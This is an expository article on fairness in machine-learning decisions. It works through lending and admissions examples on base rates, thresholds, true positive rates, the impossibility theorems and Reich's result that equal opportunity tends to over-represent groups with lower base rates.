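# Equal opportunity through over-representation: lower admission thresholds for groups with lower base rates, and what they cost

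## Base rates, thresholds and true positive rates

In machine learning, equal opportunity requires that people who would turn out well if selected have the same chance of selection regardless of group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* for decisions such as lending, college admission and promotion, where an institution chooses among applicants by predicting how they will turn out. Because these predictions are imperfect, a lender or college that holds everybody to the same standard will often turn away a larger share of the good applicants from a group in which proportionally fewer people would repay a loan or pass a course. Reich (2021) proved in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* that an institution can remove this gap only by selecting the group beyond its share of the good applicants or by predicting the group's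 outcomes more accurately. The first option often means lowering the admission threshold for the group. Reich calls gathering more data on the group, so as to recognise more of its good applicants, "affirmative information".

### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, H and L. *Qualified* applicants are those who would turn out well if selected, which here means repaying the loan. The usual notation is Y = 1 for qualified applicants and Y = 0 for everyone else. The lender must decide without knowing Y, using only a *score*, the predicted probability that the applicant is qualified. The score takes only three values to keep the arithmetic short, and all the figures are invented.

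| Score | H: applicants | H: qualified | L: applicants | L: qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 370 | 185 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 60 | 530 | 106 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 | 1,000 | 371 |

A group's *base rate* is the share of its applicants who are qualified. It is 56% in H and 37.1% in L. The letters stand only for the higher and lower base rates.

The score in the table is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches the actual frequencies in each group. Of the people with a score of 0.8, 80% are qualified in H and 80% in L, and the same holds at 0.5 and 0.2. Once a loan officer knows an applicant's score, knowing the group therefore adds nothing about the chance of repayment. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) point out in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, calibration is a property of everyone who shares a score, not of any one person. Of H's 500 top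 scorers, 100 will default, and the loan officer cannot tell from the score which ones. Calibration is also a fairly realistic assumption. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model on US census data to predict income and found that, without any special steps to calibrate it, its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. They add that this generally fails when the model cannot detect group membership.

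The lender selects applicants who score at or above a *threshold*, which is *common* if it is the same for everyone and *group-specific* if it varies by group. A lender interested only in profit would set it at the *break-even probability*, the chance of repayment at which a loan neither gains nor loses money on average. If a default costs k times what a repaid loan earns, the break-even probability is k/(k + 1). *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) derives the same cutoff for any decision-maker who weighs the two kinds of mistake in this way. With k = 2 the cutoff is two-thirds, so the lender accepts applicants who score 0.8 and refuses those who score 0.5. Because the score is calibrated, the break-even point is the same in both groups, and a lender interested only in profit has no reason to use different thresholds.

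At a common threshold of 0.8, then, the lender makes 500 loans in H and 100 in L.

| Measure | Definition | H | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | selected, as a share of all applicants | 500/1,000 = 50.0% | 100/1,000 = 10.0% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | selected, as a share of the qualified | 400/560 = 71.4% | 80/371 = 21.6% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | selected, as a share of the unqualified | 100/440 = 22.7% | 20/629 = 3.2% |
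| Positive predictive value (PPV) | qualified, as a share of the selected | 400/500 = 80.0% | 80/100 = 80.0% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | unqualified, as a share of the rejected | 340/500 = 68.0% | 609/900 = 67.7% |

The predictive values describe lending from the lender's perspective. One loan in five goes bad in either group, and a rejection is about as likely to be correct in L as in H. But an applicant in H who would repay has a 71.4% chance of getting a loan, while an equally reliable applicant in L has a 21.6% chance, and 291 of L's 371 qualified members are rejected. Unqualified members of L also get fewer loans than those in H, though few people would object to that.

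The PPVs are equal partly because the example is coarse, with only one score above the threshold. With a finely graded score, the selected members of L tend to score lower within the range above the threshold, so their PPV is somewhat lower. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, simulated 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30% and a continuous, calibrated score. At a common threshold of 0.5, the PPVs were close, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the TPRs were 71.8% and 47.4%. The gap between qualified applicants in the two groups therefore remains under a more natural distribution of scores, though it is smaller than in the lender's table.

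A group is *over-represented* when its share of the selected exceeds its share of the qualified. L supplies 371 of the 931 qualified applicants, or 39.8%, but only 100 of the 600 borrowers, or 16.7%, so it is heavily under-represented. Because the baseline is the qualified rather than all applicants, L would be over-represented if it received 45% of the loans, even though it makes up half of all applicants.

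### Equal opportunity and two neighbouring standards

Equal opportunity requires the TPR to be the same in every group. The lender falls far short of this, although lowering L's threshold to 0.5 would close the gap. Later sections cover the drawbacks of doing so. Equal opportunity places no condition on applicants who would default. *Equalised odds* is stricter because it also requires equal FPRs. *Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates, regardless of who is qualified.

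Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds largely as replacements for demographic parity, to which they had two objections. First, an institution can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. Second, when base rates differ, even perfect prediction violates demographic parity. A lender with perfect foresight would select everyone who is qualified and no one else, which would mean selecting 56% of H and 37.1% of L.

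### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The conflict between these measures led to a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica examined 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. By its figures, which Darapaneni and colleagues reproduce, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that similar proportions of the Black and white defendants labelled high-risk went on to reoffend. In the lender's terms, a "qualified" defendant is one who would not reoffend, and "selection" is a low-risk label. ProPublica's figures therefore correspond to TPRs of 55.1% for Black defendants and 76.5% for white defendants, while Northpointe defended the score by its predictive values.

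Both sides had their facts right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a line of algebra. Write p for a group's base rate and N for its size. The group then has p × N × TPR people who are selected and qualified, and (1 − p) × N × FPR who are selected and unqualified. The ratio of unqualified to qualified people among the selected is also, by definition, (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal gives

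FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

This follows from counting alone, so it holds for any method of selection, human or automated. For H, the right-hand side is 1.273 × 0.25 × 0.714 = 22.7%, and for L it is 0.590 × 0.25 × 0.216 = 3.2%. The middle factor is the same for both groups because their PPVs are equal. If their TPRs were also equal, the first factor would still differ, so H's FPR would be 2.16 times L's.

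An institution facing unequal base rates therefore has to accept a difference between groups in predictive values or error rates. If the lender insisted on a PPV of 80% in both groups and cut H's FPR to L's 3.2%, it could lend to only about 70 of H's 500 top scorers, and H's TPR would drop to 10%, below L's. If L instead had H's error rates, with a TPR of 71.4% and an FPR of 22.7%, L's PPV would be 65% against H's 80%, and its NPV 82% against 68%. Chouldechova thought that unequal PPVs might be preferable, at least in some cases, because the alternatives help one set of people (such as defendants who would not reoffend) and may worsen the disparity among the rest.

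Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and unqualified people do too. The lender's scores are calibrated but fail the other two conditions. Qualified applicants average 0.68 in H and 0.48 in L, and unqualified applicants average 0.40 in H and 0.31 in L.

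The proof starts from calibration, which makes the scores in a group add up to the number of its qualified members (in H, 500 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.5 + 300 × 0.2 = 560), so the average score equals the base rate, p. Let y be the average score among the qualified and x the average among the unqualified. Then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in two groups with different values of p, the equation can hold in both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. All three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can approximately meet the conditions only if prediction is approximately perfect or the base rates are approximately equal.

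Researchers on educational and employment tests found in the 1960s and 1970s, before the conflict came up in machine learning, that their definitions of fairness could not all hold at once. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts this history and proves a broader result than these two theorems. When base rates are unequal, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of three broad standards across groups: the same distribution of scores, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for a given score.

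The impossibility concerns equal predictive values together with *both* error rates, but equal opportunity involves only the TPR. The identity allows L to have a TPR of 71.4% and a PPV of 80%, like H, provided its FPR is about 10.5%. L cannot reach these rates in the example because only 80 of its qualified members have a score of 0.8, and the lender cannot pick out the other qualified members without a sharper prediction.

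Each proof also applies to a single output, either the score or the decision. Reich and Vijaykumar therefore redesign the score so that it is calibrated and a common threshold produces decisions with equal error rates. This is feasible if some set of decisions with equal error rates keeps each group's PPV at or above the threshold and its NPV above one minus the threshold, and they carried it out on the COMPAS data. The decisions still have unequal predictive values, as the identity requires, and they generally differ from those that the most accurate score would produce.

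### Where base rates come from

The algebra takes p as given, whatever its cause. In lending, some of the difference between groups reflects present circumstances, such as the lower incomes, larger debts and fewer assets that Reich mentions. Much of that may stem from past exclusion, since children of families unfairly deprived of resources start out with less access to them, as Barocas and colleagues observe. The two explanations are often hard to separate, and the loan goes unpaid under either.

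Mismeasurement makes the recorded base rate itself wrong. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the data record who was caught. In FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so a fair number of the people recorded as not reoffending may well have done so. If police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the measured gap between groups comes from policing. In credit, too, somebody has to define a bad risk. The Federal Reserve data that Barocas and colleagues analyse count a borrower as a bad risk after a payment 90 days late on any account, a new collection action or an adverse public record. A different cutoff would change both the base rates and who counts as qualified.

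Base rates can also change once an institution starts selecting. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people as deciding whether to comply with a requirement by weighing the burden of complying against the reward, so the base rate depends partly on the decision rule. A designer can then equalise both the error rates and the base rates, which makes the PPVs equal too, and the impossibility no longer applies. But if the whole distribution of burdens is shifted upwards in one group, this works only when the stakes of the decision differ by group.

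Which group is L depends on the setting. In Reich's lending study, it is people with at most a high-school degree. In the Broward County data, Chouldechova found reoffending rates of 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so Black defendants have the lower rate of the favourable outcome, which is not reoffending. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss advertisements for professional football, where the group with fewer interested members is presumably women. They also discuss medical tests for conditions whose frequency varies widely between groups, where the same people may be group L for one disease and group H for another.

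## Why a common threshold rejects more of the qualified in one group

The lender's common threshold produced a far lower TPR in L than in H, but the figures are invented, so we can't tell from them whether such a gap is typical. Reich argues that it is, and attributes it to uncertainty. The less a lender can learn about individual applicants, the more its predictions rely on the usual outcome for people with similar data, which is worse in L.

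### Scores shrink towards the group mean

In Reich's model every applicant has an ability A and is qualified if A is above zero. The lender never sees A. From financial data it forms the best available prediction, the score S, and whatever the data miss is an error ε:

A = S + ε.

The score S and the error are independent and normally distributed. The error averages zero in both groups, while the score averages μ, which is lower in L. S measures ability rather than a probability, but it is calibrated in the analogous sense that applicants with a score of 1 have an average ability of 1 in both groups.

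The reverse is not true. Applicants with an *ability* of 1 do not have an average *score* of 1. Write γ for the share of the variance in ability that the score accounts for, which is var(S)/(var(S) + var(ε)). The standard formula for two normal variables then gives the expected score of someone whose true ability is a:

E[S | A = a] = (1 − γ)μ + γa.

An applicant's expected score is a weighted average of the applicant's own ability and the group's mean, and the mean gets more weight when the data are less informative about ability. Reich plots a case in which H has a mean of 0, L has a mean of −1 and all the variances are 1, so γ, the weight on ability, is one half. An applicant with an ability of 1 then has an expected score of 0.5 in H and 0 in L. To have an expected score of 1, a member of H needs an ability of 2 and a member of L needs an ability of 3. The expected scores of equally able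 applicants from the two groups differ by (1 − γ) times the difference in means, which is zero only if the data determine ability exactly or the means are equal.

The true positive rates follow from the same figures. Half of H is qualified and 24% of L. Someone with a score of s is qualified with probability Φ(s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so a threshold of +1 means lending at an 84% chance of repayment or better, and a threshold of −1 means lending at 16% or better. In H, the share of applicants who are qualified and also clear a threshold c, divided by the base rate, is

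TPR = 2 × ∫ φ(s)Φ(s) ds (from c upwards) = 1 − Φ(c)²,

where φ is the normal density. That comes to 29.2% at +1 and 97.5% at −1. For L the density shifts down by one and the base rate changes, and numerical integration gives 8.6% and 88.0%. Reich's appendix takes a shortcut by treating the scores of qualified applicants as normal. They are in fact skewed, though the shortcut moves these four figures by less than a percentage point.

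At the high threshold, a qualified member of H is 3.4 times as likely to get a loan as a qualified member of L. Reich describes the effect at low thresholds as muted, since nearly everyone qualified gets a loan. But the effect looks larger when measured by rejections, because the lender turns away 12% of L's qualified members and 2.5% of H's.

Shrinkage accounts for most of this. Qualified applicants have an average score of 0.56 in H and −0.08 in L, a difference of 0.65 before rounding. Shrinkage towards a lower mean accounts for 0.50 of that difference. The other 0.15 arises because L's qualified members are closer to the line on average, with a mean ability of 0.83 against 1.13 in H.

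### Deleting group membership from the data

The lender did not need to know who belonged to which group for this calculation. Reich assumes that the financial data explain the whole difference in average ability between groups, so once the lender knows a person's income, debts and assets, knowing their group doesn't improve the prediction. A lender who can see the group therefore has no reason to revise a score or move the threshold, and deleting the group column changes no decisions. The same is true of the calibrated scores in the lender's table. In Reich's test on survey data, a score built only from assets, debt and income also gave less-educated applicants a lower TPR at every threshold.

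An X-ray carries no group label to delete, but medical imaging models can still have different error rates by race. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained some image models on radiology reports with the demographic terms removed. The classifiers built on these models still had significantly different false positive rates by race in 25 of 26 cases. The median difference was 9.2 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for models trained on the ordinary data.

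Leaving group membership out of a model changes decisions when the remaining data account for only part of the difference between groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) uses diabetes screening as an example, where "qualified" means having the disease. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes, and Asian patients have higher rates than white patients of the same age and body mass index. A model that uses only age and body mass index therefore understates the risk for Asian patients and overstates it for white patients. If doctors screen everyone whose predicted risk is at least 1.5%, they in effect apply a threshold of about 3% actual risk to Asian patients and 1% to white patients.

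White patients are group L here, so the blind model works like a lower threshold for L and a higher one for H. That moves the two TPRs towards each other, and possibly past each other. But it does so because its risk estimates are wrong, which leads doctors to test white patients at little risk and miss Asian patients at considerable risk. COMPAS has the same flaw with sex. Among defendants with a score of seven, about 55% of women and 65% of men reoffended, so a judge who treats equal scores as equal risk holds women to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no blind rule makes the best possible decisions. They add that the loss is sometimes small, and that the legal and political advantages of a blind rule may outweigh it.

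### An employer who uses group membership openly

Reich adapted the model from a much older one about wages. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, reworked a theory by the economist Edmund Phelps in which an employer tests workers and pays them what they can be expected to produce. The test score y equals the worker's true skill q plus random noise. Since the test is fallible, the employer does not take it at face value but combines it with the average skill α of the worker's group:

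predicted skill = (1 − γ)α + γy,

where γ is now the reliability of the test. With the same means as before and a reliability of one half, a test score of 1 earns a member of H a prediction of 0.5 and a member of L a prediction of 0. Averaging over the noise gives the expected prediction for a worker of true skill q as (1 − γ)α + γq, which is Reich's formula with different letters.

The models differ in where the group mean enters. In Aigner and Cain's model, the employer deliberately adds it to the assessment. A worker of skill q scores q on average in either group, so an employer who looked only at test scores would treat equally skilled workers alike on average. In Reich's model, the score already reflects the group mean, because the data that predict ability also differ between groups. Forbidding the employer to consider group membership would therefore change decisions in Aigner and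 Cain's model but not in Reich's.

Aigner and Cain thought such a ban would be unfair. Under their assumptions, a white worker is more productive on average than a Black worker with the same test score, so equal pay for equal scores would discriminate against the white worker. They also did not regard the original practice as economic discrimination, since each group's average pay matched its average productivity. But they called the resulting inequality between equally skilled workers "profoundly disturbing", given the discrimination Black workers had faced before entering the labour market. They expected this inequality to fade as employers learned more about the people they had hired.

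### What happens away from the threshold

The marginal applicants, those right at the threshold, reveal a lender's standard. The true positive rate (TPR) averages over all qualified applicants, most of whom may be far from the threshold. Two groups can therefore face the same standard but have different TPRs because their members lie at different distances from the threshold. Economists call this *infra-marginality*.

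Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, use police searches to illustrate this problem. In their example, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50%. A statistician who saw only these success rates might conclude that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence, although officers apply the same threshold to both groups.

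The rates can even mislead about which group faces the tougher standard. In another of their examples, officers search 71% of one group and 64% of the other, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Thresholds of 30% and 35% would produce these figures, but so would thresholds of 30% and 25% if the second group's risks were more spread out. Simoiu and colleagues then analysed 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the problem distorted the usual tests in practice.

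The diabetes example shows the same pattern when the model does include race. At a common threshold of 1.5%, doctors would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, they would screen 79% and 67%, respectively. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every set of group risk distributions, the threshold that gives the best decisions produces unequal selection rates and unequal false positive rates. Their theorem does not mention TPRs, but it extends to them because swapping the names of the two outcomes and of the two decisions turns a false positive rate into one minus a TPR.

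So some gap is almost inevitable, but the theorem doesn't establish which group fares worse. Reich assumes that L does.

### When L's scores are more spread out

A common threshold does not always reject more of the qualified in L. Suppose that better data give 400 of the lender's 1,000 applicants in L a score of 0.8 and the other 600 a score of 0.085. Of the 400, 320 are qualified, and of the 600, 51 are. The base rate is still 37.1%, the scores are still calibrated and the threshold is still two-thirds, but L's TPR is now 320/371, or 86.3%, well above H's 71.4%. It is higher because none of L's qualified members now has a middling score that falls below the threshold.

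Reich makes the same point by changing L's variances to 1.6 for the score and 0.4 for the error. Ability in L varies as much as before, but the score now accounts for 80% of the variation, compared with 50% in H. Reich describes the resulting TPRs as approximately equal, but direct integration shows that this depends on the threshold and on whether the lender applies it to predicted ability, as in Reich's model, or to the probability of repayment.

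| Common threshold | H | L, score explains 50% | L, score explains 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ability of +1 | 29.2% | 8.6% | 23.3% |
| Predicted ability of −1 | 97.5% | 88.0% | 98.0% |
| 84% chance of being qualified | 29.2% | 8.6% | 38.8% |
| 16% chance of being qualified | 97.5% | 88.0% | 93.2% |

A threshold on predicted ability and a threshold on the probability of repayment are equivalent when the errors are equally large in both groups. They differ once L's error is smaller, because a more certain prediction of the same ability means a higher chance of being qualified. A member of L with a predicted ability of 1 is now 94% likely to repay, compared with 84% for a member of H. A common threshold on predicted ability therefore requires a higher chance of repayment from L than from H, and L's score would have to explain about 92% of the variation before its TPR at +1 matched H's.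 A lender who cares only about repayment would use the probability instead, and with a common threshold of 84%, L's TPR would be higher than H's.

A lack of information can also reverse the gap. If the lender knew nothing about the individual members of L, it would have to give each of them a score of 0.371, the base rate. At a threshold of 0.3 they would all get loans, so L's TPR would be 100%, compared with 89.3% for H. At a threshold of two-thirds, none of them would get loans. Aigner and Cain describe a similar case with a selective employer, in which the two groups have identical abilities but the test is perfectly reliable for white workers and worthless for Black workers. If the employer hires only people predicted to be better than average, it hires half of the white workers and no Black workers. Uncertainty therefore hurts a group most when the threshold is high, and unequal uncertainty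 can hurt a group even when base rates are the same.

Aigner and Cain doubted that equal reliability was realistic. They cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. They also saw no reason for the spread of skill to be the same in both groups if a difference in average skill came from schooling and training. The institution also has some control over how well it can tell people apart. In an earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe a bank that wants to avoid minority borrowers and so predicts default from neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If the groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the bank's scores are calibrated, but it can still refuse creditworthy applicants who live in risky areas.

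### What the premise needs

L's TPR is guaranteed to be no higher than H's at every common threshold if the scores are calibrated and H's share of the applicants never falls as the score rises. Statisticians call the second condition the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) uses it to infer from lending and repayment rates whether a bank applies a double standard. Together with calibration, it also determines the direction of the TPR gap, in two steps.

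With calibrated scores, the number of qualified people in each group at a given score is the group's number of applicants at that score times the score. The ratio of H to L at each score is therefore the same among the qualified as among all applicants, and it rises with the score. This makes the ratio among the qualified at least as high above any threshold as below it, so a common threshold admits at least as large a fraction of H's qualified members as of L's.

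Reich's normal distributions satisfy the condition exactly when the scores have equal variances. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the lender's original table, H makes up 36% of applicants with a score of 0.2, 35% at 0.5 and 83% at 0.8. This slightly violates the condition, yet L still does far worse.

Gaebler and Goel expect the property to hold when outcomes are about equally hard to predict in both groups. They checked it for default on online loans, passing the bar exam, reoffending while awaiting trial and carrying contraband during a police stop, comparing Black and Hispanic people with white people each time. It held approximately in all four cases. The check is rough because they could see loan repayment only among people who had been given credit, and they lacked some of the information the decision-makers had.

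Direct evidence on error rates mostly supports this. In the simulation by Darapaneni and colleagues, the group with the lower base rate had the lower TPR at every common threshold. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022) found a TPR gap between lower-income and other neighbourhoods in credit-bureau data.

In the X-ray study, Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 models that detect findings such as pneumonia, each with one threshold for all patients. They measured how well each model ranks patients, regardless of threshold, by the probability that it scores a random image with the finding above a random image without it. Within each of two American hospitals, no model ranked patients significantly better in one racial group than in another. But false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at the first hospital and 54 at the second. Groups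 with lower false positive rates also tended to have more missed findings, as Reich's model predicts when one group's scores are lower overall. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model detected the finding in 50% of the images that showed it for Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% for white patients.

This evidence supports a gap in TPRs less strongly than a gap in false positive rates, because none of the racial differences in TPR within a single hospital was statistically significant. The study also did not identify why the scores differed, so it does not show that base rates caused the pattern. By contrast, 64 of the 117 models ranked patients within hospitals significantly better in some age bands than in others, so the predictions themselves were worse for some patients.

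## What over-representation means, and when equal opportunity requires it

The lender can close the gap in true positive rates (TPRs) by lowering L's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 and leaving H's unchanged. This adds 370 borrowers in L, of whom 185 will repay. L's TPR rises from 21.6% to 265/371, or 71.4%, which matches H's 400/560. L now has 470 of the 970 loans, or 48.5%. Whether that share is too large depends on which of at least three benchmarks one uses.

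### Three baselines

| Baseline | L's share on that baseline | L's actual share of 48.5% is |
|---|---|---|
| The loans L would get at a common threshold of 0.8 | 100/600 = 16.7% | far above |
| L's share of the qualified | 371/931 = 39.8% | above |
| L's share of the applicants | 1,000/2,000 = 50.0% | slightly below |

A common threshold is the natural baseline for measuring what a fairness rule changes. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) compare each rule with the policy of a bank that only maximises profit, which applies one break-even threshold to everybody. Against this baseline, L gets 370 extra loans. The lender can add these without taking any away from H, but a college with a fixed number of places can admit more people from L only by admitting fewer from H. Suppose the college had 600 places and drew lots when it could not admit everyone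 with the same score. To equalise the TPRs, it would have to admit about 320 people from H and 280 from L, instead of 500 and 100, and the TPR would be 45.8% in both groups.

Demographic parity uses a group's share of the applicants as its baseline. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) defines parity as a group having the same share of the favourable decisions as of the population. One advantage is that nobody needs to know who is qualified. Chouldechova thinks the measure suits hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. The applicant pool can also be the wrong population to compare with. *hyperFA*IR* (2025) notes that in science and engineering, where most candidates are often men for historical reasons, institutions commonly aim for a more equal balance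 of men and women than the pool would give. An institution with that aim would compare L's 48.5% with L's share of the public, which could be any size.

In *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information*, the later title of the paper that contains the theorem, Reich (2021) measures over-representation against a group's share of the qualified applicants. H has 500 borrowers for 560 qualified applicants. At the same ratio, L's 371 qualified applicants would get 331 loans, so L is over-represented if it gets more. The test does not depend on group size. L's share of the selected exceeds its share of the qualified exactly when its selection rate divided by its base rate is higher than H's. In the 1970s, Thorndike proposed equalizing this ratio across groups as a standard of fair testing, and Cole proposed equal TPRs (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018, *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*).

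This baseline is the hardest of the three to observe. A lender never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so it has to estimate how many of them were qualified. With calibrated scores, it can do this by adding up the scores in each group.

### Where the extra loans go

When the TPRs are equal, each group's share of the good loans equals its share of the qualified members. L has 265 of the 665 borrowers who will repay (39.8%). Any over-representation must therefore come from loans that go bad, and L has 205 of those 305 (67.2%).

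One can see how much over-representation to expect by counting the selected, qualified members of a group in two ways. As a share of the whole group, they are the base rate times the TPR. They are also the selection rate times the PPV. Setting the two equal and dividing by the base rate gives

TPR = PPV × selection rate ÷ base rate.

This is 0.800 × 0.500 ÷ 0.560 for H and 0.564 × 0.470 ÷ 0.371 for L, and both equal 71.4%. L's PPV has dropped from 80% to 56.4% because half of the added borrowers will default.

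Write s for the selection rate and p for the base rate. Dividing L's version of the identity by H's and rearranging gives

(s_L/p_L) ÷ (s_H/p_H) = (TPR_L/TPR_H) × (PPV_H/PPV_L).

The left-hand side is above 1 exactly when L is over-represented. When the TPRs are equal, the left-hand side reduces to PPV_H/PPV_L, so L is over-represented exactly when its PPV is lower than H's. In the example, the ratio is 80/56.4, or 1.42, and L has 1.42 times the 331 loans that would match its share of the qualified.

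At the common threshold of 0.8, the PPVs were equal, so the ratio was that of the TPRs, 21.6/71.4 or 0.30. L's 100 loans are 30% of 331. When the PPVs are equal, a group is under-represented by the same proportion that its TPR falls below the other group's.

### Reich's theorem

In the example, equalising the TPRs made L over-represented. Reich's theorem establishes when this has to happen. It assumes that L has the lower base rate and that prediction is imperfect in both groups, in the sense that every TPR and FPR lies strictly between 0 and 1. If L's TPR is then at least as high as H's, at least one of these statements is true:

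- L is over-represented among the selected, relative to its share of the qualified.
- L's PPV is at least as high as H's, and L's NPV is higher than H's.

To prove it, suppose that L is not over-represented, so that s_L/p_L is no larger than s_H/p_H. The TPR is the PPV times s/p, so L's TPR can be as high as H's only if L's PPV is at least as high as H's.

The argument for the NPV uses the people the institution turns away. L has the lower base rate and is not over-represented, so its selection rate must be lower too. The same double counting, applied to qualified people among the rejected, gives

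1 − TPR = (1 − NPV) × (1 − s)/p.

The factor (1 − s)/p is larger in L, because L has a higher rejection rate and a lower base rate. But L's TPR is at least as high as the other group's, so 1 − TPR is no larger in L. Therefore 1 − NPV must be smaller in L, so L's NPV is higher. Reich argues in the opposite direction, first showing that a group that is neither over-represented nor better predicted must have the lower TPR.

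The proof holds however the institution decides, whether by credit score, a loan officer's hunch or a lottery. If the lender drew 600 names at random from the 2,000 applicants, qualified people in both groups would have the same 30% chance of a loan. On average, L would get half of the loans although it has 39.8% of the qualified applicants, and its PPV would be 37.1%, compared with 56% for H.

Suppose the lender decides by thresholds on a calibrated score, so that a group's PPV is the average score of its selected members. Suppose also that the monotone likelihood ratio property holds, so that H's share of the applicants never falls as the score rises. At a common threshold, L's selected members then have an average score no higher than H's. Lowering L's threshold brings in people who score lower still, and raising H's threshold increases H's average, so either change widens the difference.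 Whenever a lender has to move a threshold to equalise the TPRs under these conditions, L therefore ends up with the lower PPV and is over-represented. The other outcome in the theorem, better predictive values for L, cannot occur unless the scores change.

Reich's model with normally distributed scores meets these conditions. When the group means are 0 and −1 and all variances are 1, a lender with a threshold of +1 for H has to lower L's to about +0.33 to bring both TPRs to 29.2%. An applicant at L's threshold then has a 63% chance of repaying, compared with 84% at H's. If the groups are equally large, L receives about 36% of the loans (by direct integration), up from 12.5% at the common threshold. L makes up 32% of the qualified applicants and half of all applicants. The baselines rank as they do in the lender's example, but L's share of the loans exceeds its share of the qualified by much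 less.

### Equal false positive rates as well

Over-representation becomes unavoidable if L's FPR must also be at least as high as H's. Reich proves this by contradiction, but it can also be read off a formula. The selected members of a group are either qualified or not, so s = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Dividing by p gives

s/p = TPR + (1 − p)/p × FPR.

The term (1 − p)/p is the number of unqualified applicants for each qualified one, which is 1.70 in L and 0.79 in H. If L's TPR and FPR are both at least as high as H's, its s/p must be higher, because its FPR applies to more unqualified applicants per qualified one. Equalised odds therefore over-represents the group with the lower base rate, however good the predictions are, as long as some unqualified people are admitted.

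The same formula shows how accurate predictions for L must be to achieve equal opportunity without over-representation. With equal TPRs, L's FPR can be at most H's FPR multiplied by L's odds of being qualified divided by H's odds. Those odds are 371/629 in L and 560/440 in H, so L's FPR can be at most 46% of H's. In the table, H stays at 500 loans and L's TPR stays at 71.4%, while L's FPR varies.

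| How the lender selects in L | L's FPR | L's PPV | Loans in L | L's share of all loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold lowered to 0.5 | 32.6% | 56.4% | 470 | 48.5% |
| Same error rates as in H | 22.7% | 65.0% | 408 | 44.9% |
| Same PPV as in H | 10.5% | 80.0% | 331 | 39.8% |
| No bad loans in L | 0% | 100% | 265 | 34.6% |

In the last row, the lender knows enough about L to avoid every default among its members, and L is *under*-represented even though the TPRs are equal. Equal opportunity over-represents whichever group has the lower PPV, so it does not inherently favour L.

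### Meeting the conditions without equal opportunity

The theorem gives necessary conditions, so an institution can satisfy one of them and still reject a larger share of L's qualified members than of H's. If the lender used a threshold of 0.5 for both groups, it would make 700 loans in H and 470 in L. L would have 40.2% of the loans, just above its 39.8% share of the qualified members, but its TPR would be 71.4%, against 89.3% for H. L would be over-represented only because its PPV is much lower than H's.

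This example does not favour L, since everybody faces the same threshold. Reich gives a more extreme case with two groups of equal size, base rates of 10% and 90%, and a decision-maker who admits virtually everyone. L then makes up half of those admitted but 10% of the qualified. When a decision-maker is lenient towards everyone, the group with the lower base rate tends to be over-represented, because those admitted come to resemble the applicants. A group's over-representation is therefore not by itself evidence that the institution has lowered the threshold for that group.

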